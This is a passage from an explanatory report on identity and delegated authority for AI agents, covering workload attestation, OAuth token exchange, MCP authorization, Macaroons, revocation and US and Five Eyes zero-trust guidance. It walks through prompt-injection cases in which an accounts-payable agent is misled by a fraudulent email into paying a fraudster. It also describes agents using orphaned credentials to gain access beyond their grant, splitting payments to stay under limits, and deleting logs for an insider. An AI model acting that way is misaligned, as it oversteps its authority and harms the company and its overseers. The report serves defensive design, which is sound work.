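The certificates are ready for use because they are compatible with SPIFFE's existing ones. The tokens are less mature. Campbell and colleagues list SPIFFE's version as beta and others as alpha or research. Their document was still a draft at the end of October 2026, although the working group had begun its final round of review by July. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026), a guide to how existing platforms supply credentials, had already left the working group for the next stage of review. After the eighth revision of the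 architecture document, API Evangelist, a website about programming interfaces, noted that nothing from the group had yet become an RFC, the form in which the IETF publishes finished standards.

Kasselman and colleagues apply this work to AI agents. Their draft describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a model of the functions a company needs rather than a product or a new protocol. They treat an agent as a kind of workload and require each agent to have exactly one identifier and a credential that expires. They call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. The rest of the model covers permissions, monitoring and audit records, mostly by referring to existing standards. One of the draft's contributors argues in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards.

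Most people who spoke about the draft at the working group's July 2026 meeting supported it, according to the IETF's notes. One participant objected that it conflated definitions, and another asked whether the group could separate agents from workloads. A third doubted that all agents are workloads, and asked whether a program with only a client name and a secret would count. That doubt seems fair, because the agent that the finance employee installed on her laptop runs under her login, and no platform is set up to attest to it. In June, according to the IETF's minutes, one supporter complained that the draft read like a "shopping list of standards" and wanted the authors to explain how the WIMSE and OAuth parts fit together.

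By 9 September, the working group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and the IETF had marked their version as replaced by an official working group document. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which may still change a great deal. Kasselman and colleagues work for companies including Okta, Ping Identity, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI, several of which sell identity products. Otsuka and colleagues, who have no such products connected with the draft, also judge authentication to be the most mature part of agent identity, and they rate SPIFFE and WIMSE as available for production use.

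### Credentials within an agent's reach

An attested identity doesn't prevent an agent from using other credentials it finds. NIST's blog post warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find "orphaned credentials", which people have left behind on a system, and use them to gain more access.

NIST connects this risk to how agents work. They receive broad instructions and may try several ways to reach a goal, which can include using a forgotten credential.

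If the accounts-payable agent found an administrator's API key in a shared folder and used it, the service that issued the key would accept it. The service's log would probably attribute the agent's actions to the administrator. Giving the agent a better way to prove its identity does not fix this as long as the service still accepts static keys.

### Credential brokering

Kasselman and colleagues say that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because a prompt injection could lead it to disclose them. The software around the model can hold the credentials instead. For example, the model writes a request to release a payment, and the software adds the credential and sends the request.

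This separation is weak if the agent has a tool for reading files or running commands, because the model could use it to read the file where the surrounding software keeps its key. Credential brokering goes further by moving the secret to an intermediary outside the agent. For example, Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, which passes on an agent's requests during a session without giving the agent reusable credentials.

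*SUDP* (2026), short for Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, also ties each use of a secret to an approved operation. It involves a requester, usually the agent, an authorizer, typically a person with a signing device, and a custodian that holds the secret. For a supplier payment, it could work like this:

1. The agent asks to release $3,200 to a specified account.
2. The custodian supplies a fresh value, so that nobody can reuse an old approval.
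3. The finance employee signs an approval for that exact payment on her phone.
4. The custodian checks her signature and confirms that the payment matches what she approved.
5. The custodian uses the secret to make the payment, without ever passing the secret to the agent.

The payment system doesn't have to change, because it receives the same kind of credential as before. An agent manipulated by a malicious email cannot leak the secret or use an approval for $3,200 to send $4,900.

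A simple broker that adds a credential to every request keeps the credential secret from the agent, but it will carry out whatever the agent asks, including the wrong payment. *SUDP* requires an approval, which helps if the employee notices the unfamiliar account number. NIST warns in a blog post that people who receive too many approval requests start to approve them without reading. The authorizer may also be another agent, which then has to catch the fraud.

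Brokering also concentrates risk, because the custodian may hold the secrets for all of a company's agents and is an obvious target, as Salesloft was. The company also has to close off other routes to the same service. If the accounts-payable agent finds an old API key for the payment system, it can bypass the custodian.

### What attestation establishes

A certificate that the payment system accepts is good evidence that the request came from the registered program on one of the company's machines. The system rejects requests from a fraudster's computer or an outdated copy of the agent on someone's laptop, unless the sender has a valid private key. This check leaves the $5,000 permission unchanged but greatly reduces the number of parties who can use it.

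The evidence covers the program, not the model. If the company rents its model over the internet, SPIRE attests only to the software that sends text to the model and carries out its replies. The model's developer could replace the model and the attestation would still succeed. SPIRE would detect an edited system prompt if the prompt was part of the registered container image, but not if the agent loaded it from a database.

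A company could make these checks stricter. Kasselman and colleagues allow the issuer to consider an agent's configuration, measurements of its software, and evidence from secure hardware before granting a credential. The IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page lists several early proposals about this kind of evidence. At the July meeting, a participant criticized one of them, saying that the evidence had to be tied to the session and pointing to a known vulnerability.

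None of these checks covers what the model has read since it started, or what it is now trying to do. Suppose the accounts-payable agent receives a certificate at 10:00 and reads the fraudster's email at 10:15. SPIRE renews the certificate at 10:30 because the machine, container image and system account are the same as before. At 10:31 the agent signs a request to send $4,900 to the fraudster's account. The signature would reveal any change a gateway made to the request along the way, but the agent itself filled in the wrong account number before signing.

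## How a person's authority is passed to an agent

The payment system can now check that a request comes from the accounts-payable agent. But the agent pays supplier bills using the finance employee's authority, so the company has to choose how she hands over that authority and how much of it.

### Impersonation and delegation

The quickest way is for the employee to give the agent her password or a token from her own login. NIST describes this as common with both personal and company credentials. The agent then impersonates her. The payment system's log shows only her name, so if a payment is fraudulent, nobody can tell from the log whether she or the agent released it.

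Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the log shows both parties. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes this from impersonation, which makes one party indistinguishable from another to any service that receives the token. With delegation, the service can identify both the party that is acting and the party it represents.

A login service can limit an impersonation token to a few actions or a single use, and it can issue a delegation token that carries all of the employee's permissions. Switching from impersonation to delegation therefore improves the record of who acted, but it changes what the agent may do only if the payment system has a separate rule for agents, such as the $5,000 limit.

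### A token exchange, step by step

Suppose the employee has logged in and the agent wants to release a payment for her. Under the standard by Jones and colleagues, the exchange could go as follows:

1. The agent authenticates to the company's login service with its own credential.
2. It sends a subject token, which represents the employee, and an actor token, which represents the agent. It also names the service it wants to use and the access it wants there.
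3. The login service checks both tokens. The employee's token may contain a field naming who is allowed to act for her, and the login service can check that the agent matches it.
4. If company policy allows the request, the login service issues a new token for the payment system.

The contents of the new token might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "finance-employee",
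  "act": { "sub": "accounts-payable-agent" },
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "scope": "payments:release",
  "exp": 1796637900
}
```

The issuer (iss) is the login service, which signs the token so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The subject (sub) is the employee and the actor (act) is the agent. The audience (aud) is the service that should accept the token, and the scope is what the token allows there. The expiry time (exp), given in seconds since the start of 1970, is 10:05 UTC on 7 December 2026. Without the "act" line, this would be an impersonation token, the only kind the agent can get if it sends no actor token.

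The standard allows the login service to make the new token narrower than the old one but doesn't require it. A broad request can also give the agent more access than anyone intended. If the agent requests one token for the contract database and the payment system with the scopes "read" and "write", it is asking for both scopes at both services, including the right to change contracts. Requesting a separate token for each service would avoid this.

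Longer chains of delegation are harder to handle. If the accounts-payable agent starts its contract reader, the helper that looks up clauses, the login service can name the contract reader as the current actor and list the accounts-payable agent inside that entry as an earlier one. But Jones and colleagues say that services must ignore earlier actors when deciding on access, so a contract database set up to reject the accounts-payable agent cannot refuse the contract reader on that ground.

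Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single handover well but lacks a way to chain several. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a draft by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (June 2026), proposes six ways to record a chain, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual draft by McGuinness (2026), addresses the more basic problem that existing specifications represent the actor inconsistently.

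### How the Model Context Protocol uses OAuth

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI applications to outside data and services. The tool sits behind an MCP server, and the agent's software acts as the client. Suppose the company puts its contract database behind such a server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the first connection works like this:

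1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the client where to find the authorization server, usually with the scopes it needs.
2. The client opens a login page in the employee's browser. She logs in and approves the access.
3. The authorization server gives the client a temporary code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client has to name the MCP server it wants the token for.
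4. The client sends the token with every request, and the MCP server checks that the token was meant for it.

An MCP server must not accept or pass on tokens meant for other services. Without this rule, a malicious contract server could take the employee's token and try to use it on the payment system. A server that needs data from a third system must therefore get a separate token for that system. South noted in 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised this step and that developers often built their own solutions.

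The July 2026 revision of MCP added few new ideas about authorization. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), a post for the Agentic AI Foundation, describes the changes as clarifications of established OAuth practice. One change requires clients to check which authorization server sent a response, if the response names the server.

Authorization remains optional in MCP. A server that runs on the same computer as the client and communicates with it directly should take its credentials from the local environment instead of using the OAuth procedure. Those credentials may well be a long-lived API key. The specification does not cover how the authorization server works, so the company's login service determines whether the token names the agent as a separate actor.

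### Three additions to OAuth

The sample token allows the agent to release payments, but it has no field for the amount or the supplier. Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF has published as a standard (RFC 9396), add structured details. For the accounts-payable agent, these might be:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "supplier": "Northfield Paper",
  "account": "account number in the contract",
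  "max_amount": 5000
}]
```

If the grant contains the account number from the contract, it doesn't cover the fraudster's $4,900 request. The company still needs a payment system that supports these fields. Someone other than the agent also has to supply the account number, because if the agent takes it from the latest email, the grant will contain the fraudster's account.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft, covers access to another organisation's service. Ordinarily, an employee approves each connection on a web page, without involving her company's identity provider (the service that handles its logins). Under the draft, the agent's application sends the identity provider proof of her login. The provider checks company policy and signs a grant addressed to the other organisation, which issues its own token if it accepts the grant.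 Administrators can allow or block connections centrally, but the employee no longer confirms each one herself.

The May 2026 version was an IETF working-group draft set to expire on 22 November. Developers are already building on it before the standard is final. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) reports that in June MCP added a form of company-managed authorization based on this grant.

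The draft *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) covers what happens after a request enters the company's systems, where one payment may pass through half a dozen internal services. The first service exchanges the incoming access token for a signed token that lasts minutes at most. The new token identifies the user or program behind the request and can include details that must not change along the way, such as the payment amount. Each later service receives the same token and can check that its instructions match.

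This draft is further along. The working group had reached consensus on it by August 2026 and planned to send it to the IETF's steering group in December. An extension for AI agents is much less mature. The April version of *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) added one field for the agent and another for the person or system that started it. In May, the extension was still an individual draft that no working group had adopted.

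### Attenuation

All these tokens should obey attenuation, the rule that authority may shrink at each handover but never grow. Let a grant *G* be the set of all requests it permits, where each request specifies an action, a resource and details such as an amount. If *G₀* is the employee's own authority and each later grant comes from the one before, then:

G₀ ⊇ G₁ ⊇ G₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Gₙ

The symbol ⊇ means that the set on the left contains everything in the set on the right. For the invented company, the chain might be:

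| Grant | Payments it permits | Contracts it permits reading |
|---|---|---|
| G₀, the employee | Up to $50,000 each, to any supplier | All |
| G₁, the accounts-payable agent | Up to $5,000 each, to Northfield Paper | Northfield's |
| G₂, the contract reader | None | Northfield's |

A prompt injection hidden in a contract could still mislead the contract reader but could not make it release a payment, because *G₂* contains no payments.

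An agent may also have limits that do not come from the employee. The company might bar all its agents from payments outside the country, for example. A system should therefore permit only what the user, the agent and the task all allow:

effective authority = U ∩ A ∩ T

Here *U* is what the user may do, *A* is what the company lets this agent do for anyone, and *T* is what the current task allows. A $3,200 payment to Northfield is in all three sets. A $6,000 payment is in *U* but not in *T*, so the system refuses it.

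If the system takes the union, U ∪ A ∪ T, it permits anything that at least one of the sets allows. The employee may release $50,000, so the agent may too, and the $5,000 limit has no effect. The union can also give a person the agent's permissions. Suppose the agent serves several departments, so the company gives it its own account that can read every supplier's contract. A warehouse clerk who isn't allowed to read contracts could then get one by asking the agent, which would make the agent a confused deputy.

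An agent may hold both the employee's token and a key for its own account. If its software tries the second credential whenever a service rejects the first, the agent can in effect do anything that either credential allows, even if no policy combines their permissions.

Group chats are a harder case, because several people with different permissions may instruct the same agent and read its answers. South reports that no popular protocol supports shared agents, and recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output. In a channel that includes the warehouse clerk, this restriction would stop the agent from quoting a contract even to the finance employee.

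### Macaroons

With token exchange, the agent has to contact the login service for every narrower token. That gives the company central control but adds delay. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting anyone.

The issuer starts with a secret key *K* and computes a code from the token's identifier. The function it uses, HMAC, is easy to compute with the key, but nobody can work backwards from the result to the key. Each restriction produces a new code, with the previous code serving as the key:

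s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "supplier = Northfield; any payment ≤ $5,000")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "action = read")

The accounts-payable agent holds *s₁*. It adds "action = read", computes *s₂*, and gives the contract reader the identifier, both restrictions and *s₂*. The contract database, which needs access to *K*, recomputes the codes and checks that the request meets every restriction. The contract reader cannot remove "action = read" without *s₁*, which it never received. South also describes Biscuits, a newer format that allows the same offline narrowing.

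The cryptography prevents a token from gaining permissions, but it doesn't require anyone to remove permissions before passing the token on. The accounts-payable agent could hand over its own token unchanged, and the contract reader could then release payments. Someone also has to choose the right restrictions. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that selects permissions by comparing their meaning with the task and then issues Macaroons. If it selects too many permissions at the start, the cryptography will still enforce the overly broad grant.

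### Taking authority back

If the employee cancels her original token to withdraw the accounts-payable agent's authority, the agent's token may remain valid. Jones and colleagues note that token exchange creates no tight link between the two. South calls revocation largely unsolved for Macaroons, because the issuer may not know which copies with narrower permissions exist.

It can also be unclear who should lose access. Suppose the company's procurement agent uses the same contract reader. When the accounts-payable agent's grant to the contract reader ends, the contract reader should keep working for procurement. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat delegation as a graph *G*, with agents as points and grants as arrows. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of valid grants leads to it from a trusted starting point. If *reach(G)* is the set of all such agents, then withdrawing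 a single grant *e* should remove:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "without", so the formula gives the agents that had authority before the withdrawal and have no path left afterward. One common shortcut, cutting off everything downstream of the withdrawn grant, would disable the contract reader even though procurement still needs it. Another, cutting off only agents in the company's own registry, can miss an outside translation agent that got its access through the contract reader.

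A system can also leave access in place by mistake when a company withdraws several grants at once. If the company withdraws the accounts-payable and procurement grants together, the contract reader should lose its access. But a system that checks each withdrawal separately finds the other path still there each time, so it removes nothing. Liu and colleagues sampled 39,991 sets of withdrawals in random graphs, and in about 21% of them this method missed at least one agent that should have lost access.

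They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another source of authority, the formula kept the agent active and the downstream shortcut disabled it. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, so it shows that the software works but is little evidence of how often companies will face the problem. Their survey of 28 open-source applications is more informative. Of the 47 workflow graphs they extracted, 31 had a component with more than one incoming connection, although not every connection grants authority.

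The formula has to be applied to each permission separately. Otherwise, procurement's grant to read contracts might preserve a payment permission that came only from accounts payable. The formula also doesn't cover workflows in which two people must approve, since one remaining path would not be enough.

Liu and colleagues leave the delivery of revocation notices to other systems. They suggest budgeting for the number of operations an agent might carry out before a revocation takes effect, calculated as its rate of work times the sum of the credential's lifetime and the delivery delay. If the accounts-payable agent releases one $4,900 payment a minute, its token lasts five minutes and the notice takes one minute to arrive, the agent could release six payments, or $29,400. South proposes limiting a token's number of uses as well as its lifetime. A token good for three payments would cap the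 loss at $14,700.

### Human approval and consent fatigue

A grant narrow enough to be safe will sometimes be too narrow for the job. If Northfield sends a genuine invoice for $6,000, the agent would usually ask the employee to approve it. Her approval doesn't violate attenuation, because the wider grant is still within her own $50,000 limit.

MCP lets a client request more permissions during a task through a procedure called step-up authorization. When a server rejects a request for lack of permission, the client should ask for a new token that covers both the scopes it requested before and the ones it now needs. This keeps the agent from losing access halfway through a task. But the procedure doesn't include a way to give up permissions the agent has finished with, so a long task can end with a much broader grant than any single step required.

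The employee may not be at her desk when the agent asks for approval. South recommends Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which sends the request to her phone with a description of the action while the agent carries on with other work. Otsuka and colleagues object that this cannot keep up with the speed at which agents operate. South makes a similar point about approvals in general, giving the example of an advertising agent that is told once to reallocate a budget and makes hundreds of changes within seconds.

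NIST uses the term "consent fatigue" for the habit of approving requests without reading them. It compares this to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker with a stolen password sends login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim approves one. An agent's own requests can have the same effect without an attacker, and the company then has a record of human approval for a payment that nobody really considered.

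The comparison makes the risk plausible, but NIST gives no measurement of how often people approve agents' requests. An approval rate would also be hard to interpret. If an agent makes 200 requests and one is fraudulent, someone who approves everything has a rate of 100%, while someone who reads each request and rejects only the fraudulent one has a rate of 99.5%. A better test would insert known bad requests and count how many of them people reject.

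Most of the proposed remedies reduce the number of questions. South suggests that administrators set machine-enforced limits in advance, such as a monthly budget, and that a system approve routine actions automatically and send unusual ones to a person. For the accounts-payable agent, the system could approve a payment to a known account but ask a person about a changed account number.

An employee can instead approve a whole task at once. South describes systems in which the user approves a goal in ordinary language and software translates it into specific permissions. NIST mentions "flight plans", which set out an agent's actions for approval before it starts. Both spare the employee repeated prompts, but she has to judge steps that the agent may later need to change. South acknowledges that authorizing a flexible agent in advance conflicts with least privilege.

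Software can also learn from the user's earlier answers. Zhou and Zhang describe Janus, which first applies the user's standing rules, then passes the remaining requests to an assistant that can consult the user. The user has fewer questions to read, but the assistant's errors can affect what is approved.

### Purposes and combinations

The employee gave the agent her authority so that it could pay what the company owes. The token contains a limit, a supplier and perhaps an account number, but none of these shows whether the company owes a particular bill. If Northfield sends the same $3,200 invoice twice by mistake, the token allows the agent to pay it twice.

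Transaction Tokens can partly record a purpose. Tulshibagwale and colleagues say that the token's context should include the transaction's intent, defined as narrowly as possible. If the company records the purpose as "pay invoice 1187", the payment system can refuse to pay that invoice again, but no service can check a request against "pay suppliers what we owe them". Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, has the user sign an instruction and then a specific purchase. For tasks the user has authorized in advance, the agent can approve the purchase itself if it exactly meets the signed conditions. In both designs, a service can enforce only the part of the purpose that someone has written as conditions it can check.

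A grant in the sense used above is a set of individual requests, so it cannot permit two requests separately and forbid them together. For example, the agent is allowed to read Northfield's contract and to email suppliers, so it can send Northfield's prices to a competitor. Removing either permission would prevent this, but the agent needs both for its job. It can also split a $49,000 payment into ten payments of $4,900, each within its limit.

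Enforcing such a limit requires a record of what the agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that tracks a session's history and budget and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee holds only if it decides requests one at a time. If two copies of the agent share a $5,000 budget and the system checks their requests at the same moment, both checks can show the full $5,000 available, so the copies can spend $10,000 in total.

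## What zero-trust frameworks require for AI agents

The company can now choose among several ways to identify its accounts-payable agent, check its credentials and pass it authority. Government agencies have published guidance on which to use, but very little of it binds private companies. Some of the guidance covers software in general, and some deals specifically with AI agents.

### NSA's person and non-person entities

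The most detailed instructions come from the US National Security Agency. In January 2026 it began publishing its Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines, mainly for the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War), its suppliers and the operators of national security systems. The guidelines follow the department's zero trust strategy, which contains 152 activities, such as listing all users or issuing certificates to devices. The department counts 91 of these towards its "target level" of zero trust and the other 61 towards an "advanced level".

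NSA divides the target-level work into three phases. In the Discovery phase, an organisation carries out 14 activities to identify its data, devices, users and software. Phase One adds 36 activities that build a secure foundation, and Phase Two adds 41 that begin to connect the different security systems. NSA (2026) released the guidelines for the last two phases on 30 January. For the advanced level, the agency has said only that it may write guidelines later.

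Every party in the guidelines is either a person entity or a non-person entity. NSA defines a non-person entity as something with a digital identity that "acts in cyberspace but is not a human actor". Its examples include organisations, hardware devices and software applications. An AI agent is a software application, so the definition already covers it.

NSA's glossary has no entry for AI agents. The only agent it defines is an "endpoint agent", a program on a laptop or server that communicates with a central system. The glossary also defines identity as the physical and behavioural characteristics "by which an individual is uniquely recognizable", which makes little sense for software such as a payroll program or an AI agent. NSA took that definition from NIST's general glossary, so it probably doesn't reflect a considered position.

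### Where an agent fits among the pillars

NSA sorts its activities into seven pillars: users, devices, applications and workloads, data, networks, automation, and analytics. The two activities that give non-person entities their identities are in the devices pillar, though someone looking for an agent's identity would probably start with users or applications.

In Activity 2.1.2 of NSA's *Device Pillar*, the organisation issues X.509 certificates to its managed devices and to other non-person entities that support these certificates, such as web servers, routers and applications. In Activity 2.1.3, it registers non-person entities, including service accounts, with its identity provider. By the end of that activity, each entity should have "static attributes" in the identity provider, have an exception based on a risk analysis, or be marked for retirement.

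For the accounts-payable agent, this would mean a certificate and a directory entry, which the company could provide with the systems described earlier. Static attributes suit things that rarely change, such as the department that owns a router, but not an agent's prompt, tools or model.

NSA also advises organisations to write a policy on when certificates may be shared, for example for particular application integrations or service accounts, and to protect shared certificates with strong controls. Sharing a certificate does little harm among ten identical web servers but more between agents that need different permissions, such as the accounts-payable agent and its contract reader.

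The user pillar mostly covers people, even where its scope is wider. In NSA's *User Pillar*, the official description of the first activity, a user inventory, mentions identity sources for both person and non-person entities, but the tasks that follow cover only people. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) gives the same tasks. In these tasks, an organisation lists its login systems, extracts user names and groups, converts email addresses to lower case so that records match, and identifies administrators and other privileged users.

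The NSA guidelines also tie account changes to stages of employment: onboarding, a change of role, and offboarding. None of these prompts a review when a developer gives an agent a new tool.

The more adaptive controls have a similar slant. In one of NSA's examples, an administrator logs in from an unfamiliar device in an unusual place. The system rates the risk as medium, restricts the account to read-only access and alerts the security team. When the team confirms that someone has taken over the account, the system raises the risk to high and removes all access. This is a good use of context for a human login, but the accounts-payable agent calls from the same company server whether it is paying Northfield or the fraudster, so neither the device nor the location would raise its risk rating.

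The policy decision point belongs to another pillar. NSA's *Automation and Orchestration Pillar* describes an organisation whose access rules depend on the identity of person entities, the "compliance" of non-person entities and the sensitivity of the data. For a device, compliance includes having a current certificate, up-to-date patches and an approved configuration. A server that meets those conditions is usually safe to connect, but an agent could meet them all and still act on instructions in a malicious email it has just read.

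An advantage of NSA's approach is that its categories are broad enough for an organisation to apply to agents today, including the general rule that it should authenticate and approve every request. But none of the 91 target-level activities has delegation or the purpose of a request in its title. The activities on data include tagging, which organisations use to classify data and prevent leaks. Tagging could help stop the agent from sending Northfield's prices to a competitor, but it would not stop the agent from acting on an instruction that came from outside.

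### Who has to follow the guidelines

NSA states that its guidelines are not "prescriptive or mandatory". Organisations can choose where to start and adapt the activities to their own systems. However, Executive Order 14028 requires federal agencies to adopt a zero trust architecture, and a separate presidential memorandum covers national security systems. The U.S. Army's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* mentions a department-wide mandate to achieve zero trust by fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. A military organisation therefore has to reach the target but can take a different route from the one NSA describes.

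The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a zero-trust maturity model for civilian agencies, and NSA counts it among the foundational documents on zero trust. Agencies use it to rate their progress from "traditional" to "optimal" in areas such as identity, devices and data. The model includes non-person entities among the identities an agency should manage. Version 2.0, the one NSA cites, has no separate requirements for AI agents.

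The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the zero trust plans of 22 civilian agencies with selected general guidance from NIST and the White House budget office. *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) reports that five agencies had fully addressed the guidance by August 2026 and 17 had not. Officials cited limited staff and funding, among other reasons. GAO made 40 recommendations to the 17 agencies. Thirteen agreed with them, and four neither agreed nor disagreed.

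GAO assessed only plans, so some of the 17 agencies may have good security despite poor plans. Still, an agency that lacks the staff to finish a plan for people and devices is unlikely to have much time to adapt it to agents.

### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), including NSA and CISA, published guidance specifically about AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is addressed to governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. It is only advice, and the agencies state in a disclaimer that the material is general and that they accept no responsibility for losses from relying on it.

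The agencies recommend managing AI security within existing frameworks, including zero trust, instead of treating it as a separate discipline. They also acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always work for autonomous agents. Much of their advice is therefore to make familiar controls stricter.

They want developers to build each agent as a distinct principal, with its own keys or certificates. This is stricter than the NSA guidelines of four months earlier, which do not rule out shared certificates. Agents should use mutual TLS whenever they call a service or one another. The organisation should keep a registry of its agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key missing from it. Denying access works only if an unregistered agent has to identify itself, and the agent using the finance employee's login does not have to.

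For authorization, the agencies recommend a central policy decision point that checks identity and permissions for each request. Agents should supply fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call and prove that they are running unmodified code. High-impact actions should require credentials issued only when the agent needs them.

An invented scenario in the guidance shows why a check at the start is not enough. An organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up account information. It adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing the component's privileges, and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker then takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on stored authorization decisions, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. Because the organisation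 has not properly separated its agents, the attacker can also reach those that handle billing and refunds.

Checking every request centrally is demanding, as NIST conceded in 2020, and agents make it harder because they can send requests much faster than an employee. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners don't estimate the cost or delay. A company might reasonably check every payment centrally and use stored rules for requests to read a public price list.

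### Delegation and separate roles

The agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They would also prohibit "unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". This could mean that every delegation needs approval, an expiry time and a record, or that an agent may delegate without approval as long as it sets an expiry time and keeps a record. The agencies probably intend the stricter reading, since they want organisations to keep privileges narrow.

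They also recommend limiting an agent's privileges to what each subtask needs and revoking extra rights as soon as the subtask ends. This is close to attenuation, but they do not state the general rule that authority may only shrink along a delegation chain.

The agencies also recommend giving agents separate roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". In the invented company, one agent could read invoices and contracts while another released payments. A malicious email would then reach an agent that cannot pay anyone. The email could still do harm, because the reading agent has to pass on an amount and an account number, and the number might be the fraudster's. The agencies therefore advise strict controls on what agents pass to each other. For example, the paying agent could accept only account numbers already on file.

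Their scenario about privileges closely resembles the case of the accounts-payable agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and inherits the agent's access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent appears to have done everything.

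An attacker who can change contracts can defeat the rule that compares the destination account with the one in the contract, by putting the new account number in the contract first. A company that relies on a record to check an agent's actions should not let the agent write to that record. The agencies likewise say that agents should not be able to write to logs.

In another scenario, an organisation lets an agent install software patches and gives it write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it acts on the union of permissions described earlier. Using the intersection instead would have blocked this insider, but not an administrator with the same intentions. This is presumably why the agencies also want a person to approve any request to delete logs.

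### Purpose and the origin of data

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further than NSA's guidelines in checking what an agent is trying to do. They recommend confirming that the system has interpreted the user's intent correctly before it acts. They also recommend comparing the agent's current objectives with an approved specification and flagging any mismatch between its stated intentions and its behaviour. A second agent can check new tasks against policy.

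These checks would catch an agent that was supposed to pay invoices but started exporting the supplier database. They are weaker against the fraudster's email. The accounts-payable agent may report that it intends to pay Northfield's outstanding $4,900 to the supplier's new bank account, and then do so. Its behaviour would match both its stated intention and its approved objective of paying suppliers, but it would be wrong about who owns the account. A second agent might notice the error, but if it uses the same model and reads the same email, it could easily make the same mistake.

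The agencies also recommend that authorized commands carry a cryptographic signature. In principle, this distinguishes the employee's instructions from those the fraudster puts in an email, because the fraudster cannot sign as the employee. But the agent still has to read unsigned invoices to learn what the company owes, and those can contain injected prompts. The signature helps only if software outside the model blocks actions that no signed command covers. The agencies do not explain how that software would decide which actions a broad command like "pay this month's suppliers" covers.

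The agencies say that agents "should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions". This leaves the judgment to the language model, the component that prompt injection misleads. They add some protections, including filters for malicious instructions, a clear ranking of which instructions take priority, and logs of the tools the agent used and the information it retrieved. The logs would help an investigator trace the payment back to the fraudster's email, but by then the money may be gone. The agencies never say that the policy decision point should take the origin of the data into account.

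Human approval is the most practical safeguard the agencies offer for this case. They want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. The company could require it for every payment to a new bank account, even if the agent classifies the payment as routine. For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, and for high-stakes actions they also want a person's approval.

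### Low-risk tasks only

The guidance begins with its strictest advice, that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task could be reduced or dropped, since that may be safer than giving it to an agent.

The accounts-payable agent would probably fail this test, because it reads confidential contracts and moves money. The company could still let it match invoices with contracts and prepare payments for the employee to release. That is much safer, but it saves her less time and brings back consent fatigue.

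The rest of the guidance is harder to reconcile with this restriction. The agencies explain how to approve high-stakes actions, and they recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in stages as people learn its limits. They presumably expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks against this advice. A reader could also take the restriction as a starting point, since the agencies conclude by recommending that organisations begin with low-risk tasks and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

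The agencies have good reason to be cautious. They note that many methods for evaluating agents are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which they say can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. A permission system can't fully make up for this, because someone still has to decide how much access is safe.

Government users also feel pressure to give agents broad access. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, telling a conference in August that AI had "completely spun ZeroTrust on its head". He said organisations had gone from granting the least access possible to giving an agent everything it needs to work independently. He considers a common identity system the only way to begin solving this. Such a system would show which agents have broad access,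 but officials would still have to decide which agents should have it.

Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that NIST, CISA and NSA have listed ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents involving rogue agents. These practices are also voluntary.

### NIST's open questions

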